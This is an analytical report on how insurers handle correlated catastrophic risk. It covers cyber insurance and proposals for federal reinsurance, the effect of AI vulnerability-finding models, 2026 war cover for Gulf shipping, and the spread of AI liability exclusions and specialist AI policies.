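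Large companies have meanwhile become more expensive to insure. At Chubb, the biggest American cyber insurer, claims from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue fell from about 15 per 100 policies to about 10, but the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. The expected loss on each policy therefore rose by about a third, from $330,000 to $440,000. An analyst at AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, says in Reinsurance News that prices rose at once when losses grew in the ransomware years, but this time they kept falling.

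### How large a catastrophe could be

The trend in ordinary claims is a poor guide to how much insurers would lose in an attack on thousands of policyholders at once. Trout collects estimates of such a loss, some of which appear below.

| Year | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Cost to the US economy over five years, in chosen scenarios | $1,024 billion |
| 2018 | Cost to the world's financial sector in a one-in-100-year event | $270–350 billion |
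| 2019 | Insured losses in the United States, in chosen scenarios | $23.8 billion |
| 2022 | Insured losses in the United Kingdom, in chosen scenarios | £29 billion |
| 2023 | Insured losses in the United States in a one-in-250-year event | $30 billion |

Trout suggests that the estimates may differ by no more than a factor of ten after accounting for differences in what they measure. That is still a wide range for an insurer deciding how much capital to hold. Insured losses are also much smaller than economic losses largely because insurers cover so little of the damage. Insurance pays for about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber attacks, according to a study by international regulators that Hinton cites, and only 10–20% of small and midsize businesses buy cyber insurance.

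The 2023 estimate equals about three years of American cyber premiums. Holding $30 billion of capital against it would cost $3 billion a year at the 10% return used in earlier examples. After paying 2025's claims, insurers had about $4.4 billion of premiums left, which also had to cover brokers' commissions, staff and other expenses. A company that sold only cyber insurance could barely afford this, but most cyber insurers can because the same capital also backs their other policies.

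Insurers also pass some of the risk to investors through cyber catastrophe bonds, and placed more than $1.3 billion of them in 2025. Beazley and Chubb both issued new ones that December, and the reinsurer Hannover Re followed in March 2026 with a bond for failures of cloud computing services. The bonds show that investors will accept the risk at a price, but $1.3 billion is about 4% of the 2023 estimate.

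### Should the government reinsure cyber losses?

FDD argues that private reinsurance cannot solve the problem. An insurer can balance the risk of Florida hurricanes against that of Japanese earthquakes, but companies in both places use the same few operating systems and cloud providers. A reinsurer that covers several cyber insurers may therefore face claims from all of them for the same attack. The reinsurer Swiss Re took a similar view in September 2026, saying that extreme accumulations of cyber losses by definition exceed what private companies can carry (Hinton, *Swiss Re*, 2026).

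The institute wants Congress to create a separate federal programme that would share losses with insurers and recover the money later. It would work much as the terrorism scheme does, but no official would have to certify the attack. Payments would start once the whole industry's cyber losses passed a set amount. Insurers that joined would have to share anonymised data on claims and on victims' security, which researchers could use to learn which precautions work.

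The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act already covers some cyber attacks in theory, but its criteria fit them badly. A 2025 GAO report, summarised in Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, found that many attacks might not count as violent or dangerous, might not clearly aim to coerce the population or government, and might not meet the Act's rules on where the damage occurs. The Treasury would also have to find out who the attackers were. The American Academy of Actuaries' *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* recommends a standard for cyber attacks that does not depend on identifying the attackers, since that may take a long time.

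The same letter contains good evidence against the case for a new programme. Reinsurers were offering more cyber cover than insurers wanted in 2026, and the risk-adjusted price of contracts that pay only above a set loss fell by 32% in January. Those prices would probably have risen if accumulation were already keeping capital out of the market. FDD notes that American insurers paid about $3 billion of cyber claims in 2023, while the White House estimated that malicious cyber activity cost $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. Much of that gap exists because businesses do not buy policies, and some losses, such as stolen trade secrets, are hard to insure at all.

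GAO wants any programme to limit moral hazard by requiring or rewarding better security, but insurers have struggled to do this themselves. FDD writes in its letter that insurers still rely heavily on what customers report about their security and rarely use the claims process to enforce good security.

Reinsurance is cheap today, but it may not stay available after a catastrophe. Many reinsurers left after Hurricane Andrew, and cyber reinsurers have not yet faced a comparable loss. A scheme already in place could keep insurers selling during such a shortage. But FDD would limit the scheme to risks that insurers already cover and exclude cyber war. The scheme would therefore support the part of the market that already has plenty of sellers, and a company whose policy excludes major state attacks would still have no cover for one. FDD argues that the government should insure war damage directly,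 or pay for it afterwards, because asking private companies to price it would be unrealistic.

### AI models that find software flaws

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds software flaws very quickly. By 22 May it had found an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in widely used open-source software, and Anthropic could confirm that only 97 had been dealt with, according to Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). Each flaw may exist on the computers of thousands of policyholders, so attackers with a similar model could greatly increase the risk of many claims at once.

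Insurers began by discussing what their policies should cover. *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026) quoted a British broker who expected some insurers to exclude attacks carried out with AI, and who thought Lloyd's might require this across its market, as it had for state-backed attacks. Such exclusions have not become standard. In guidance published by Airmic, an association of risk managers, the broker Willis Towers Watson explained that cyber policies generally cover an attack whatever tools the attacker used. Over 60 American insurance groups have filed exclusions for AI, but these mostly apply to other kinds of policy.

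Insurers neither left nor raised prices, even though AI had made a catastrophe look more likely. One reason is that they price from past claims, which do not yet include many AI attacks. Another is that a company that raised its prices alone would lose customers to its competitors. Brokers expected prices to stay low unless large losses appeared. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes a scenario in which prices stay too low for another year or two, and insurers then raise them sharply, as in 2021, and offer less cover.

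The first large test came in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. Attackers were using the flaws four days before the official fixes came out on 21 October, and soon made millions of attempts. *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026) reported that insurers had still not received many claims by early November. An executive at the cyber insurer Coalition explained the delay by saying that crashing a server is easy but taking control of it can require weeks of work, and that PHP runs in so many versions that an attack built for one often fails on the next. AI may shorten the delay. With its help, researchers at the security firm Wiz took a week to build an attack that would once have taken a top team months.

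According to the reinsurance broker Marsh Re, the early losses came mostly from companies that shut down their own systems as a precaution (Cueto, 2026, *PHP2Shell shutdowns test cyber policy triggers*). A policy that pays for lost income only after a break-in would not cover those losses. AM Best said that insurers had long been reluctant to take on much more cyber risk because they feared that one flaw could hit many customers (Howard, 2026, *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*).

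Underwriters are now paying more attention to how quickly customers fix known flaws. Some policies already tied cover to this before Mythos. Chubb (2021) offers a clause that gives customers 45 days to install a fix. After that, they bear a share of any loss the flaw causes, and the share rises at 90, 180 and 365 days. Some British and Canadian insurers have gone further and refused claims for serious flaws left unfixed for 30 days, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (2025). Coalition, which does not use such exclusions, says they are not widespread and that brokers resist them.

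These clauses give customers a reason to act quickly, but many could not comply. The median company rated by Moody's takes 87 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers are known to be using. If AI keeps adding to the list of such flaws faster than companies can fix them, a 45-day clause will shift more of the loss to customers each year, even if its wording stays the same.

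## Ships in the Gulf in 2026: a likely loss that stayed insurable at a price

Cyber insurers have not yet had to pay for a true catastrophe, but marine war insurers spent much of 2026 covering ships in a strait where Iran was attacking vessels. Except for a few days at the start of the war, they kept offering cover, and by July they were charging 30 to 100 times the old price. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that insurers tend to withdraw when a very large loss starts to look likely.

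### How war cover for ships works

A merchant ship needs several kinds of insurance. Hull cover pays for damage to the ship. Liability cover, called protection and indemnity (P&I), pays for crew injuries, oil spills and damage to other people's property. Twelve mutual insurers, known as P&I clubs, provide liability cover for about 90% of the world's tonnage. Shipowners buy most of their war cover separately, much of it in London.

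Shipowners pay for war cover by the year, and in peacetime it costs very little. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London, compares the premium to insuring a family car for less than £1 a year. The annual premium does not cover trips into waters that a committee of London underwriters has listed as dangerous. For those trips, an owner asks for a quote for a single voyage, often limited to seven days, and pays a percentage of the ship's insured value. Owners normally have 24 hours to accept a quote. Insurers cut this to 12 hours in March for the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Daily Sabah's *Ship insurers weigh war risks for critical but perilous Gulf route* quotes a broker as saying that prices were changing almost hourly.

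Insurers can also cancel cover, usually with three to seven days' notice. The old cover continues until the notice runs out. The insurer then offers new terms, which the owner can accept or reject. An executive at the American P&I Club called this "more of a rerating than a cancellation" in Green's *'The market is behaving as it should'*. Without the right to cancel, the executive argued, insurers would either refuse to sell annual war cover or charge every owner for a war that most would never meet. When a notice arrives, though, an owner can't tell from it whether the insurer will offer new terms or withdraw.

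### The first week

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones. On 1 March, several P&I clubs gave 72 hours' notice that they would end certain war cover in the Gulf. By 3 March all twelve had done so, according to Dyson (2026).

The clubs were following their reinsurers. NorthStandard had received a notice of cancellation from its reinsurers, and another club, Skuld, expected reinsurers to withdraw capacity at short notice (Argus Media's *Skuld, NorthStandard cancel some Mideast cover* (2026)). Reinsurers had good reason to worry about many losses at once, because about 1,000 ships, with hulls worth more than $25 billion in total, were in the Gulf and nearby waters (Schuler's *Insurers Say War Cover Still Available for Gulf Voyages* (2026)).

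The notices removed less cover than the headlines suggested. They mainly affected companies that charter ships and owners who pay the clubs a fixed premium. The clubs' mutual cover for shipowners continued, along with the extra war cover attached to it (Schuler (2026), *Gulf War Risk Insurance Pulled as Reinsurers Exit*).

The gap in hull cover was more serious. Dyson reported on 3 March that owners who wanted to cross the strait were finding such cover almost impossible to buy. Two days later the International Union of Marine Insurance, a trade body, said that insurers would cover single voyages, and by 6 March the broker Marsh could give a typical price. Some hull insurers had probably withdrawn from the strait, but the market as a whole was offering cover again within a week.

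Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell from an average of 135 ships a day in February to fewer than 10 in early March, according to *War cover available for Hormuz trades but transit challenges remain* (Lin, 2026).

### What a crossing cost

The prices below are estimates from brokers and market participants for ships crossing the strait. They come from Green, Lin, Insurance Journal's *Maritime Insurance Premiums Surge as Iran Conflict Widens* (2026), Bloomberg Law's *Shipping Insurance Costs to Cross Hormuz Soar After Ship Attacks* (2026) and S&P Global's *Middle East shipping insurance costs rise on Hormuz risks* (2026). The last column is calculated from these prices.

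| Date in 2026 | Price as a share of hull value | Cost for a $100 million tanker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 0.1–0.25% | $100,000–250,000 |
| 6 March | 1–1.5% | $1–1.5 million |
| Mid-March | About 5% | About $5 million |
| Just before the June truce | 4.5–6% | $4.5–6 million |
| Just after the truce | 3–4% | $3–4 million |
| 22 July | 7.5–10% | $7.5–10 million |

Owners could pay very different amounts. Some owners of stranded tankers paid 10% in mid-March, while owners of others that crossed later that month paid about 0.8% after a no-claims discount, according to Mohindru (2026), in *War risk insurance cost off highs but still elevated in Persian Gulf*. Owners of ships with American or Israeli links paid more. The percentages also understate the increase, because insurers shortened the period each premium covered.

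Suppose a $100 million tanker crosses once a month at 3%. It pays $36 million a year, more than a third of its value. If the whole premium were expected loss, and every loss were total, each voyage would have a 3% chance of destroying the ship, so:

**yearly chance of loss = 1 − (1 − 0.03)¹² ≈ 31%**

At a premium of 10% a voyage, the same calculation gives a 72% chance of loss. The true chance must be lower, since the premium also includes a loading and many attacks only damage a ship. Tizes's *The Insurance Chokepoint* describes a March attack aimed at the rudder and propeller to disable the ship without sinking it.

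Even so, the July price was not absurd. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, recorded eight ships hit between 13 and 20 July. On 20 July, 16 ships crossed. If 16 had crossed on each of those eight days, one crossing in 16, or about 6%, would have ended in a hit. Traffic may well have been heavier on the earlier days, which would make the rate lower.

Earlier that month, the IMO's secretary-general had complained that prices were not falling as conditions improved and asked governments to pressure insurers (Lin (2026), *IMO chief urges governments to curb high insurance rates, prompts insurers' backlash*). Insurers replied that prices reflected the risk and were well below their peak. Two weeks later the price had more than doubled because Iran had stepped up its attacks, so the insurers' caution about the truce looks justified.

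### Did lost cover keep the ships away?

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls the withdrawal of insurance "a major factor" in the closure of the strait. It argues that the end of P&I war cover on 5 March made the economic risk too high for owners, even if they could find willing crews. An analyst at the maritime data firm Windward told Global Reinsurance at the time that traffic had collapsed partly because reinsurers withdrew. Windward's *What Role Did Marine Insurers Play in Halting Hormuz Traffic?* explains that without adequate insurance, an owner can't charter out a ship and a trader can't finance the cargo.

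The Lloyd's Market Association answered on 23 March that cover had been available and that owners and captains were staying away because of the danger to crews. It had surveyed the main war insurers at Lloyd's in the week after the fighting began. Of those that responded, 88% were still willing to insure hulls and over 90% to insure cargo.

Both sides have a reason to prefer their own answer. CSIS uses the Gulf to introduce an argument for government action on a different kind of insurance, and that argument is stronger if a lack of insurance can stop a trade. The association represents the insurers that politicians were blaming. Its survey is also weak evidence, because the statement does not give the number of firms that replied, and a firm that is willing to insure hulls may charge a price nobody would accept.

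The timing is evidence against the CSIS account. Only four ships crossed on 3 March, by Windward's count, two days before the clubs' cover ended. Owners might have held back ships that would still be in the Gulf on 5 March, but that doesn't explain why loaded ships near the strait didn't leave while they still had cover. The hull market's brief closure better explains those first days, but traffic did not recover when hull cover returned. S&P Global's *Tankers take insurance at record premiums; yet stay away from Hormuz* (2026) reported on 9 March that at least four tanker companies had bought war cover at the new prices and that most insured owners were still avoiding the strait. Three shipowners with vessels in the Gulf said privately that their main concern was the safety of their crews, according to Carrier Management. Unlike the insurers, they had no obvious reason to protect the insurance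 industry's reputation.

The strongest evidence that the attacks deterred shipowners more than the price of insurance did comes from comparing March with June. On 8 March, when insuring a crossing cost 1% to 3% of a ship's value, four ships crossed. On 22 June, a few days after the truce, it cost 3% to 4% and 35 ships crossed. More owners sailed at the higher price because the strait had become safer. When the truce broke down in July, brokers and underwriters received fewer requests for quotes (Jergler (2026), *Hormuz Ship Insurance Demand Drops as Owners Get Nervous*), which fits the same explanation.

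The price of insurance probably deterred some ships. The shipbroker BRS found evidence that smaller tankers carrying refined products were staying away because, unlike crude tankers, they did not earn enough to cover the premium (S&P Global's *Hormuz insurance costs deter clean tankers more than crude carriers* (2026)). The effect seems to have been small, since the Gulf's exports of refined products and crude oil fell by similar amounts. In May they were 76% and 78% below their 2025 levels, respectively. Tizes argues that danger and insurance costs compound each other, because banks and charterers become more cautious when premiums rise. This is plausible, but it makes insurance a secondary cause of the fall in exports.

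The Gulf only partly passes the test set out at the start, because few shipowners bought the cover. Insurers kept offering it with adequate limits, but one underwriter reported in March that owners were accepting fewer than 1% of quotes. This is weaker evidence that the price was too high than it would be for hurricane policies, because shipowners could also avoid the loss by staying in port, and many who could afford the premium did so.

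### The American reinsurance facility

President Trump thought the problem was a lack of insurance. On 3 March he ordered the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a government lender and insurer, to provide cover for Gulf shipping. The facility began at $20 billion and grew to $40 billion in April, half from the DFC and half from Chubb and six other American insurers (Maritime Professional's *DFC, Chubb Announce Additional Partners and Maritime Reinsurance Coverage*). Chubb (2026) said it would set the prices and terms, issue the policies, take on some of the risk and handle claims.

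About two months after its launch, the facility had not insured any ships (Sellers, *Washington's $40 billion Hormuz insurance fix*). Chubb's chief executive had explained in April that the government designed the cover for ships sailing in American naval convoys, and there had been no convoys (Schuler (2026), *Chubb Says U.S. Hormuz Insurance Backstop Stalled*). In early May the navy guided two ships through the strait in an operation called Project Freedom, which the President paused after less than 48 hours. By mid-June, Tizes writes, the facility had still not provided cover on any meaningful scale.

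London brokers and underwriters have presented this as proof that nobody needed the money. They compete with the facility, so they are not neutral. Owners also could not use the facility without a convoy, which makes it a poor test of whether they wanted it. Owners of American-linked ships had the most to gain. Green cites quotes of $10 million to $14 million for one crossing by an American-linked very large crude carrier, and a government-backed policy might have been cheaper. The convoys would have been worth more to owners than the insurance, because an escort lowers both the chance of a hit and the cost of one.

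We can learn more from what insurers did without the facility. On 19 June, just after the truce, Chubb and several Lloyd's syndicates formed a private group offering up to $200 million of hull and liability cover and another $200 million for cargo. Insurers offered more private cover as soon as the danger seemed to fall, while the public money was still almost unused.

### The tanker war and the Black Sea

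Marine insurers stayed in the Gulf throughout the longer Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, when Iraq attacked 283 ships and Iran attacked 168 over eight years. Premiums were typically around 5% of hull value, or up to 7.5% by another estimate. Owners kept sailing at prices as high as those of March 2026, which is further evidence that price alone did not empty the strait in 2026. But attacks were less frequent in the earlier war, averaging about one a week, compared with eight in eight days in July 2026, when far fewer ships were crossing. Tizes adds that the risk in 2026 was harder to model because nobody could map the mines that Iran had reportedly laid.

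The Black Sea in 2022 is good evidence that cover can return quickly, but weaker evidence that it can do so without state help. After Russia invaded Ukraine, insurers cancelled some war cover, and the first quotes for new cover were higher than those of the tanker war. Prices settled as insurers learned how often ships were being hit. Ukraine's grain ships, however, sailed under a special facility that Marsh arranged with the Ukrainian government and Lloyd's underwriters. The Lloyd's Market Association cites the facility as an example of the London market's inventiveness, while Tizes believes that commercial insurance would not have worked there without state backing.

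### Why insurers could stay

War insurers commit themselves for only days at a time, so a pricing mistake affects just the voyages already under way. California's home insurers had to keep each policy for a year and wait for a regulator to approve higher rates. In the Gulf, buyers had agreed in advance that the price could change, and no official had to approve the new one.

Short contracts also reduce the amount an insurer must charge for capital. Suppose an insurer holds the full $100 million against one tanker for a seven-day voyage. At the 10% yearly return from the earlier examples, this costs about $190,000, or 0.19% of the hull value. If the ship has a 2.5% chance of total loss, the expected loss is $2.5 million and the premium is about $2.7 million. Capital accounts for only 7% of that premium, compared with 94% for the floodplain insurer facing a 0.6% yearly chance of flood. The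 tanker insurer can use the same money to back another voyage when the first ends, while the floodplain insurer must keep its money ready all year for a flood that will probably not come. A likely loss can therefore be easier to insure than an unlikely one if the insurer has to hold capital against it for a much shorter time.

The calculation works because the insurer knows the most it can lose on a ship. Marsh estimated in July that insurers worldwide could provide $2.5 billion to $3 billion of cover for a single hull, and most ships using the strait were worth less than $100 million. Aviation insurers had similar notice clauses in 2001, but they feared damage on the ground, which has no such natural limit.

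Insurers also find out quickly whether they have charged enough. News of an attack usually arrives within hours, and a few weeks of crossings give them more evidence about the danger than a floodplain insurer gets in decades. Settling claims may take longer. Sellers quotes a lawyer who warns that the US government does not officially call the conflict a war, which could affect whether war policies pay.

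The Gulf is therefore a better test of how insurers treat a likely loss than of how they treat a tail risk. At 3% a voyage, losing one ship is no longer a remote possibility. The tail risk was that hundreds of ships would be lost or trapped together, and reinsurers retreated from that risk in the first week. War policies can also pay for a ship that is trapped for long enough, typically six months to a year, so a long closure could produce many claims at once even without further attacks. Quoting voyage by voyage lets an insurer turn away new arrivals once it covers enough ships in one place, but it does not reduce the insurer's exposure to the ships it already covers.

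In late July Marsh warned that the market might start to hold back. Lloyd's List's *The Daily View* reported that some underwriters were already avoiding ships with Saudi connections because the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen allied with Iran, were attacking Saudi exports. Its editor thought insurers' willingness to provide cover could become a bigger constraint than the attacks. In September an average of only about 17 ships a day were crossing the Strait of Hormuz (MarineLink's *Hormuz Shipping Traffic Remains Well Below Recent Average*, 2026). Insurers were by then facing a bill of $2 billion, but the market had stayed open throughout, according to *Marine insurers count $2bn bill as Rotterdam gathering weighs market* (Sellers, 2026).

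## AI: exclusions spread through ordinary business policies

War insurers in the Gulf knew what each ship was worth and could change their prices within hours. An insurer that sells a shop or a law firm a year of liability cover often doesn't know whether the customer uses AI, or for what. Much of the standard policy wording is older than today's chatbots and neither names nor excludes AI, so most cover for AI losses is implicit, which insurers call "silent" cover. Many American insurers have now asked regulators for permission to exclude these losses, although AI has not yet caused a loss large enough to threaten their solvency.

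### What the exclusions remove

ISO, which drafted the 2006 virus exclusion, has written three optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Insurers have been able to use them since January 2026. Two change the commercial general liability policy, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. The policy also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. The third changes a separate type of cover for harm caused by a company's products or finished work.

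The insurer W.R. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for three other kinds of policy. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders or others sue a company's managers. Errors and omissions insurance pays for professional mistakes, and fiduciary insurance protects people who run employee benefit plans.

Suppose a retailer's chatbot tells a customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix. The customer mixes them, is hospitalized by the fumes, and sues the retailer for $2 million. Without an AI exclusion, the retailer's general liability policy would probably cover the claim. The table shows how each exclusion would affect this claim, based on the descriptions in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

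| Exclusion | Policy it changes | Losses it removes | Would the policy pay the injured customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | No |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only | Yes |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage | No |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, fiduciary | Almost any claim about the use or development of AI | Probably not, even without the exclusion |

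If the chatbot had instead falsely called the customer a thief, CG 40 48 would remove the cover as well. Berkley's exclusion extends to a company's policies and procedures on AI, so it would matter if the retailer's shareholders sued its directors for failing to supervise the chatbot. It would also affect an accountant whose chatbot gave a client bad tax advice. Losses from a chatbot's wrong information can be tiny. Air Canada, for example, had to pay CAD 812 after its chatbot misinformed a passenger.

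The ISO exclusions apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI. American courts have often read that phrase to require only a loose causal connection, though they also tend to read unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour. The cleaning products are an easy case because the chatbot itself gave the advice. Suppose instead that an employee uses an AI tool to draft a product label, edits the draft, and doesn't notice that it lacks a warning. An insurer could argue that a resulting injury arose out of generative AI, and the company could blame careless editing. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case yet shows how courts will read these exclusions.

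Berkley's exclusion is broader still, since it applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. That could happen, but a plaintiff usually wants the defendant to be insured, so a careful lawyer has good reason to leave AI out. The wording is more dangerous for companies when AI is so central to the case that the complaint has to mention it.

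### How far insurers have retreated

More than 60 American insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and most filings rely on the ISO forms. CSIS lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, Great American, Fairfax and Berkley among these groups. It also cites a 23 April 2026 report by the news site The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses.

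That figure counts requests, not policies that exclude AI, and an approved exclusion has no effect until an insurer adds it to a policy. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* names AIG among the companies seeking clearance, but AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In July 2026, neither McMullin nor Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at ISO's parent company, Verisk, knew how many insurers had adopted them. McMullin expected rapid adoption, but thought competition might hold some insurers back, since a policy with a broad AI exclusion is harder to sell. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI.

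A widely used grid exaggerates how far insurers have withdrawn from AI risks. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international research body, published it in October 2025. It sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business policy, and marks 13 of the 112 combinations as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. CSIS treats the grid as a measure of the withdrawal, but many of the combinations would lack cover even if AI weren't involved, because each policy has its own purpose. Directors' and officers' insurance, for example, doesn't normally pay for a customer's injuries, whatever caused them. The grid also came out before the ISO forms took effect, and it shows cover for bodily injury and property damage as still available under general liability policies.

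Filings can also understate how far insurers have withdrawn, because surplus lines insurers, which sell outside the ordinary state rules, generally don't need approval for their wording. A count of exclusions would also leave out other insurers that cover AI losses under their cyber or errors and omissions policies but cap the payout at a small fraction of the policy's limit.

Insurers have obtained the right to withdraw, but how many have used it is unknown. The share of renewed policies that contain an AI exclusion, along with any change in their premiums, would show how far insurers have withdrawn. An insurer can use an approved AI exclusion at any renewal, whereas the conditional exclusions filed before the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act lapsed in 2014 depended on an event that most people thought unlikely.

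### Why insurers want to exclude AI

Insurers mostly complain that they can't see what they are covering. "It's too much of a black box," said Dennis Bertram, who runs specialist insurer Mosaic's European cyber business, in remarks Futurism quotes from the Financial Times. Mosaic covers some software with AI built into it but won't cover risks from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and found that their views rested mostly on opinion, since underwriters collected little information about how customers used AI. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

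This resembles the market for insuring underground tanks, because a retailer knows whether anyone tested its chatbot before customers used it, but the insurer usually does not. Mosaic's refusal also fits the interviews by Kunreuther and colleagues, in which reinsurers were more reluctant to cover a risk when they distrusted the information about it than when the risk was unfamiliar.

A second complaint is that AI losses vary too much in size to price. CSIS cites Air Canada's loss of CAD 812, the engineering firm Arup's loss of $25 million, and the $1.5 billion that the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright case. It attributes all of these to AI systems that confidently produce false content, which is wrong for at least two of them. Criminals used a fake video call to trick an Arup employee into sending them money, and Anthropic's case concerned books it had copied. Insurers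 already treat fraud, copyright and bad advice as separate risks, and each should be easier to price alone than as part of a single AI category.

Growing litigation gives insurers another reason to exclude AI risks. American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in 2025 alone. The first figure is so high because few companies used such systems in 2021. The counts, reported by Carrier Management, come from Testudo, a company that underwrites AI risks and therefore benefits when businesses worry about them. Patent and copyright claims made up about 23% of the cases, and most of those would not be claims for bodily injury or property damage.

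Lam defends exclusions because they let an underwriter keep insuring a customer's other risks. Without them, Lam said, insurers "might just walk away from the risk". The aftermath of California's Northridge earthquake supports this, because insurers that had to offer earthquake cover restricted home insurance as well. A business that loses cover for its chatbot is still better off than one that can't insure its warehouse or delivery vans.

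### One fault, thousands of claims

The fear of correlated claims comes closer than any of these reasons to explaining why insurers would refuse cover at any price. Thousands of unrelated companies use the same few AI models, so a single fault, such as a consistent error in medical advice, could harm all their customers. Kevin Kalinich, who leads work on such risks at the broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a developer's mistake that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses, which he called "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

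The premium formula shows how much a fault shared by many customers matters. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of a $1 million AI claim. It expects 100 claims, or $100 million, in an average year and about 126 claims in a one-in-200 year. At the 10% return used in earlier examples, the premium is about $10,300 per customer. Now suppose 3,000 of the customers use the same model, which also has a 1% yearly chance of a fault that costs each of them $1 million.

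| | Independent claims only | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100 million | $130 million |
| Money needed at the 99.5% level | $126 million | About $3.1 billion |
| Premium per customer | About $10,300 | About $42,700 |

The expected loss rises by 30%, but the premium quadruples. An insurer that excluded only the shared fault could keep selling cover for ordinary chatbot mistakes at close to the original price. Lloyd's made a similar distinction when it excluded only the most damaging state-backed cyber attacks. The ISO forms make no such distinction, so CG 40 47 excludes a claim from the single customer who mixed the wrong cleaning products as well as claims from the thousands whom one faulty model might harm.

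Insurers would find it harder to tell a routine claim from the start of a catastrophe with AI than with a cyber attack. NotPetya spread within hours, so its scale was soon clear. If a hiring tool had a hidden bias, rejected applicants might sue different employers over several years, and the first employer's insurer could not tell whether more claims would follow. That delay would also make the worst case less severe in one respect, since insurers would have time to raise money and change their terms before all the claims arrived.

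CSIS argues that AI is worse than cyber risk because a cyber breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. This understates cyber risk, since the NotPetya attack spread across many companies, and CSIS cites the CrowdStrike failure as an example of what it fears from AI. Insurers absorbed the CrowdStrike losses fairly easily, so a shared fault need not be ruinous. The losses from a shared AI fault would depend on how many customers it affected and how much harm each suffered, and insurers have very little evidence about either.

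### The cover on offer

Some companies do sell affirmative cover for AI. The main American and European products that CSIS describes are below.

| Seller | What it covers | Known limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than promised | The insurer and customer agree on an accuracy target or error rate in advance |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulation | Up to $25 million per customer |
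| AIUC | Harm from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision | Up to $50 million; the customer must meet AIUC's safety standard, with outside tests every quarter |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium and large businesses |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of EU AI law | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |
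| CFC | AI losses within seven existing kinds of policy | Available since June 2026 |

The newer companies on this list do not necessarily bring new capital. Armilla is a managing general agent, so it designs and sells policies but does not carry the risk. Chaucer and Axis, two groups in the Lloyd's market, do that. Testudo launched its product with Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, which finds capacity for others but does not supply it.

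AIUC's tests directly address the complaint that AI systems are black boxes, as tank inspections addressed a similar problem with leaking petrol. The tests work best when the customer controls the system. AXA XL's cover excludes businesses that only use a service such as ChatGPT, although they far outnumber businesses with their own models and are often less able to judge the risk.

For routine harms, these products look like the start of repricing. If the retailer in the earlier example had $10 million of general liability cover and lost the AI part of it, a specialist policy might replace the whole amount. The retailer would have to check that the new policy covers bodily injury, since several of these products mainly cover poor performance or regulatory breaches. There seems to be demand: in a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries, more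 than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. But people often say in surveys that they would buy insurance and then don't, as Marsh found with pandemic insurance in 2018.

Large companies face a bigger gap. A Fortune 500 company can buy billions of dollars of cover in established lines such as property insurance, but none of these specialists is known to offer more than $50 million. The specialists also face the same accumulation risk as the insurers they hope to replace. If 100 customers with $50 million policies all relied on one faulty model, the companies behind those policies could owe $5 billion.

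### What AI developers can buy

AI developers have found it hard to insure themselves. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks through Aon. One source familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower, but all the sources agreed that it fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face. Kalinich has said that insurers don't yet have enough capacity to cover developers of the leading models.

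Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was at least five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. Semafor reported that some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds, and that the company had raised $32 billion from investors by then. Anthropic could therefore pay without much help from insurers. Its case is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because copying books to train a model is a deliberate business decision, which liability insurance often doesn't cover, and the harm was limited to those books.

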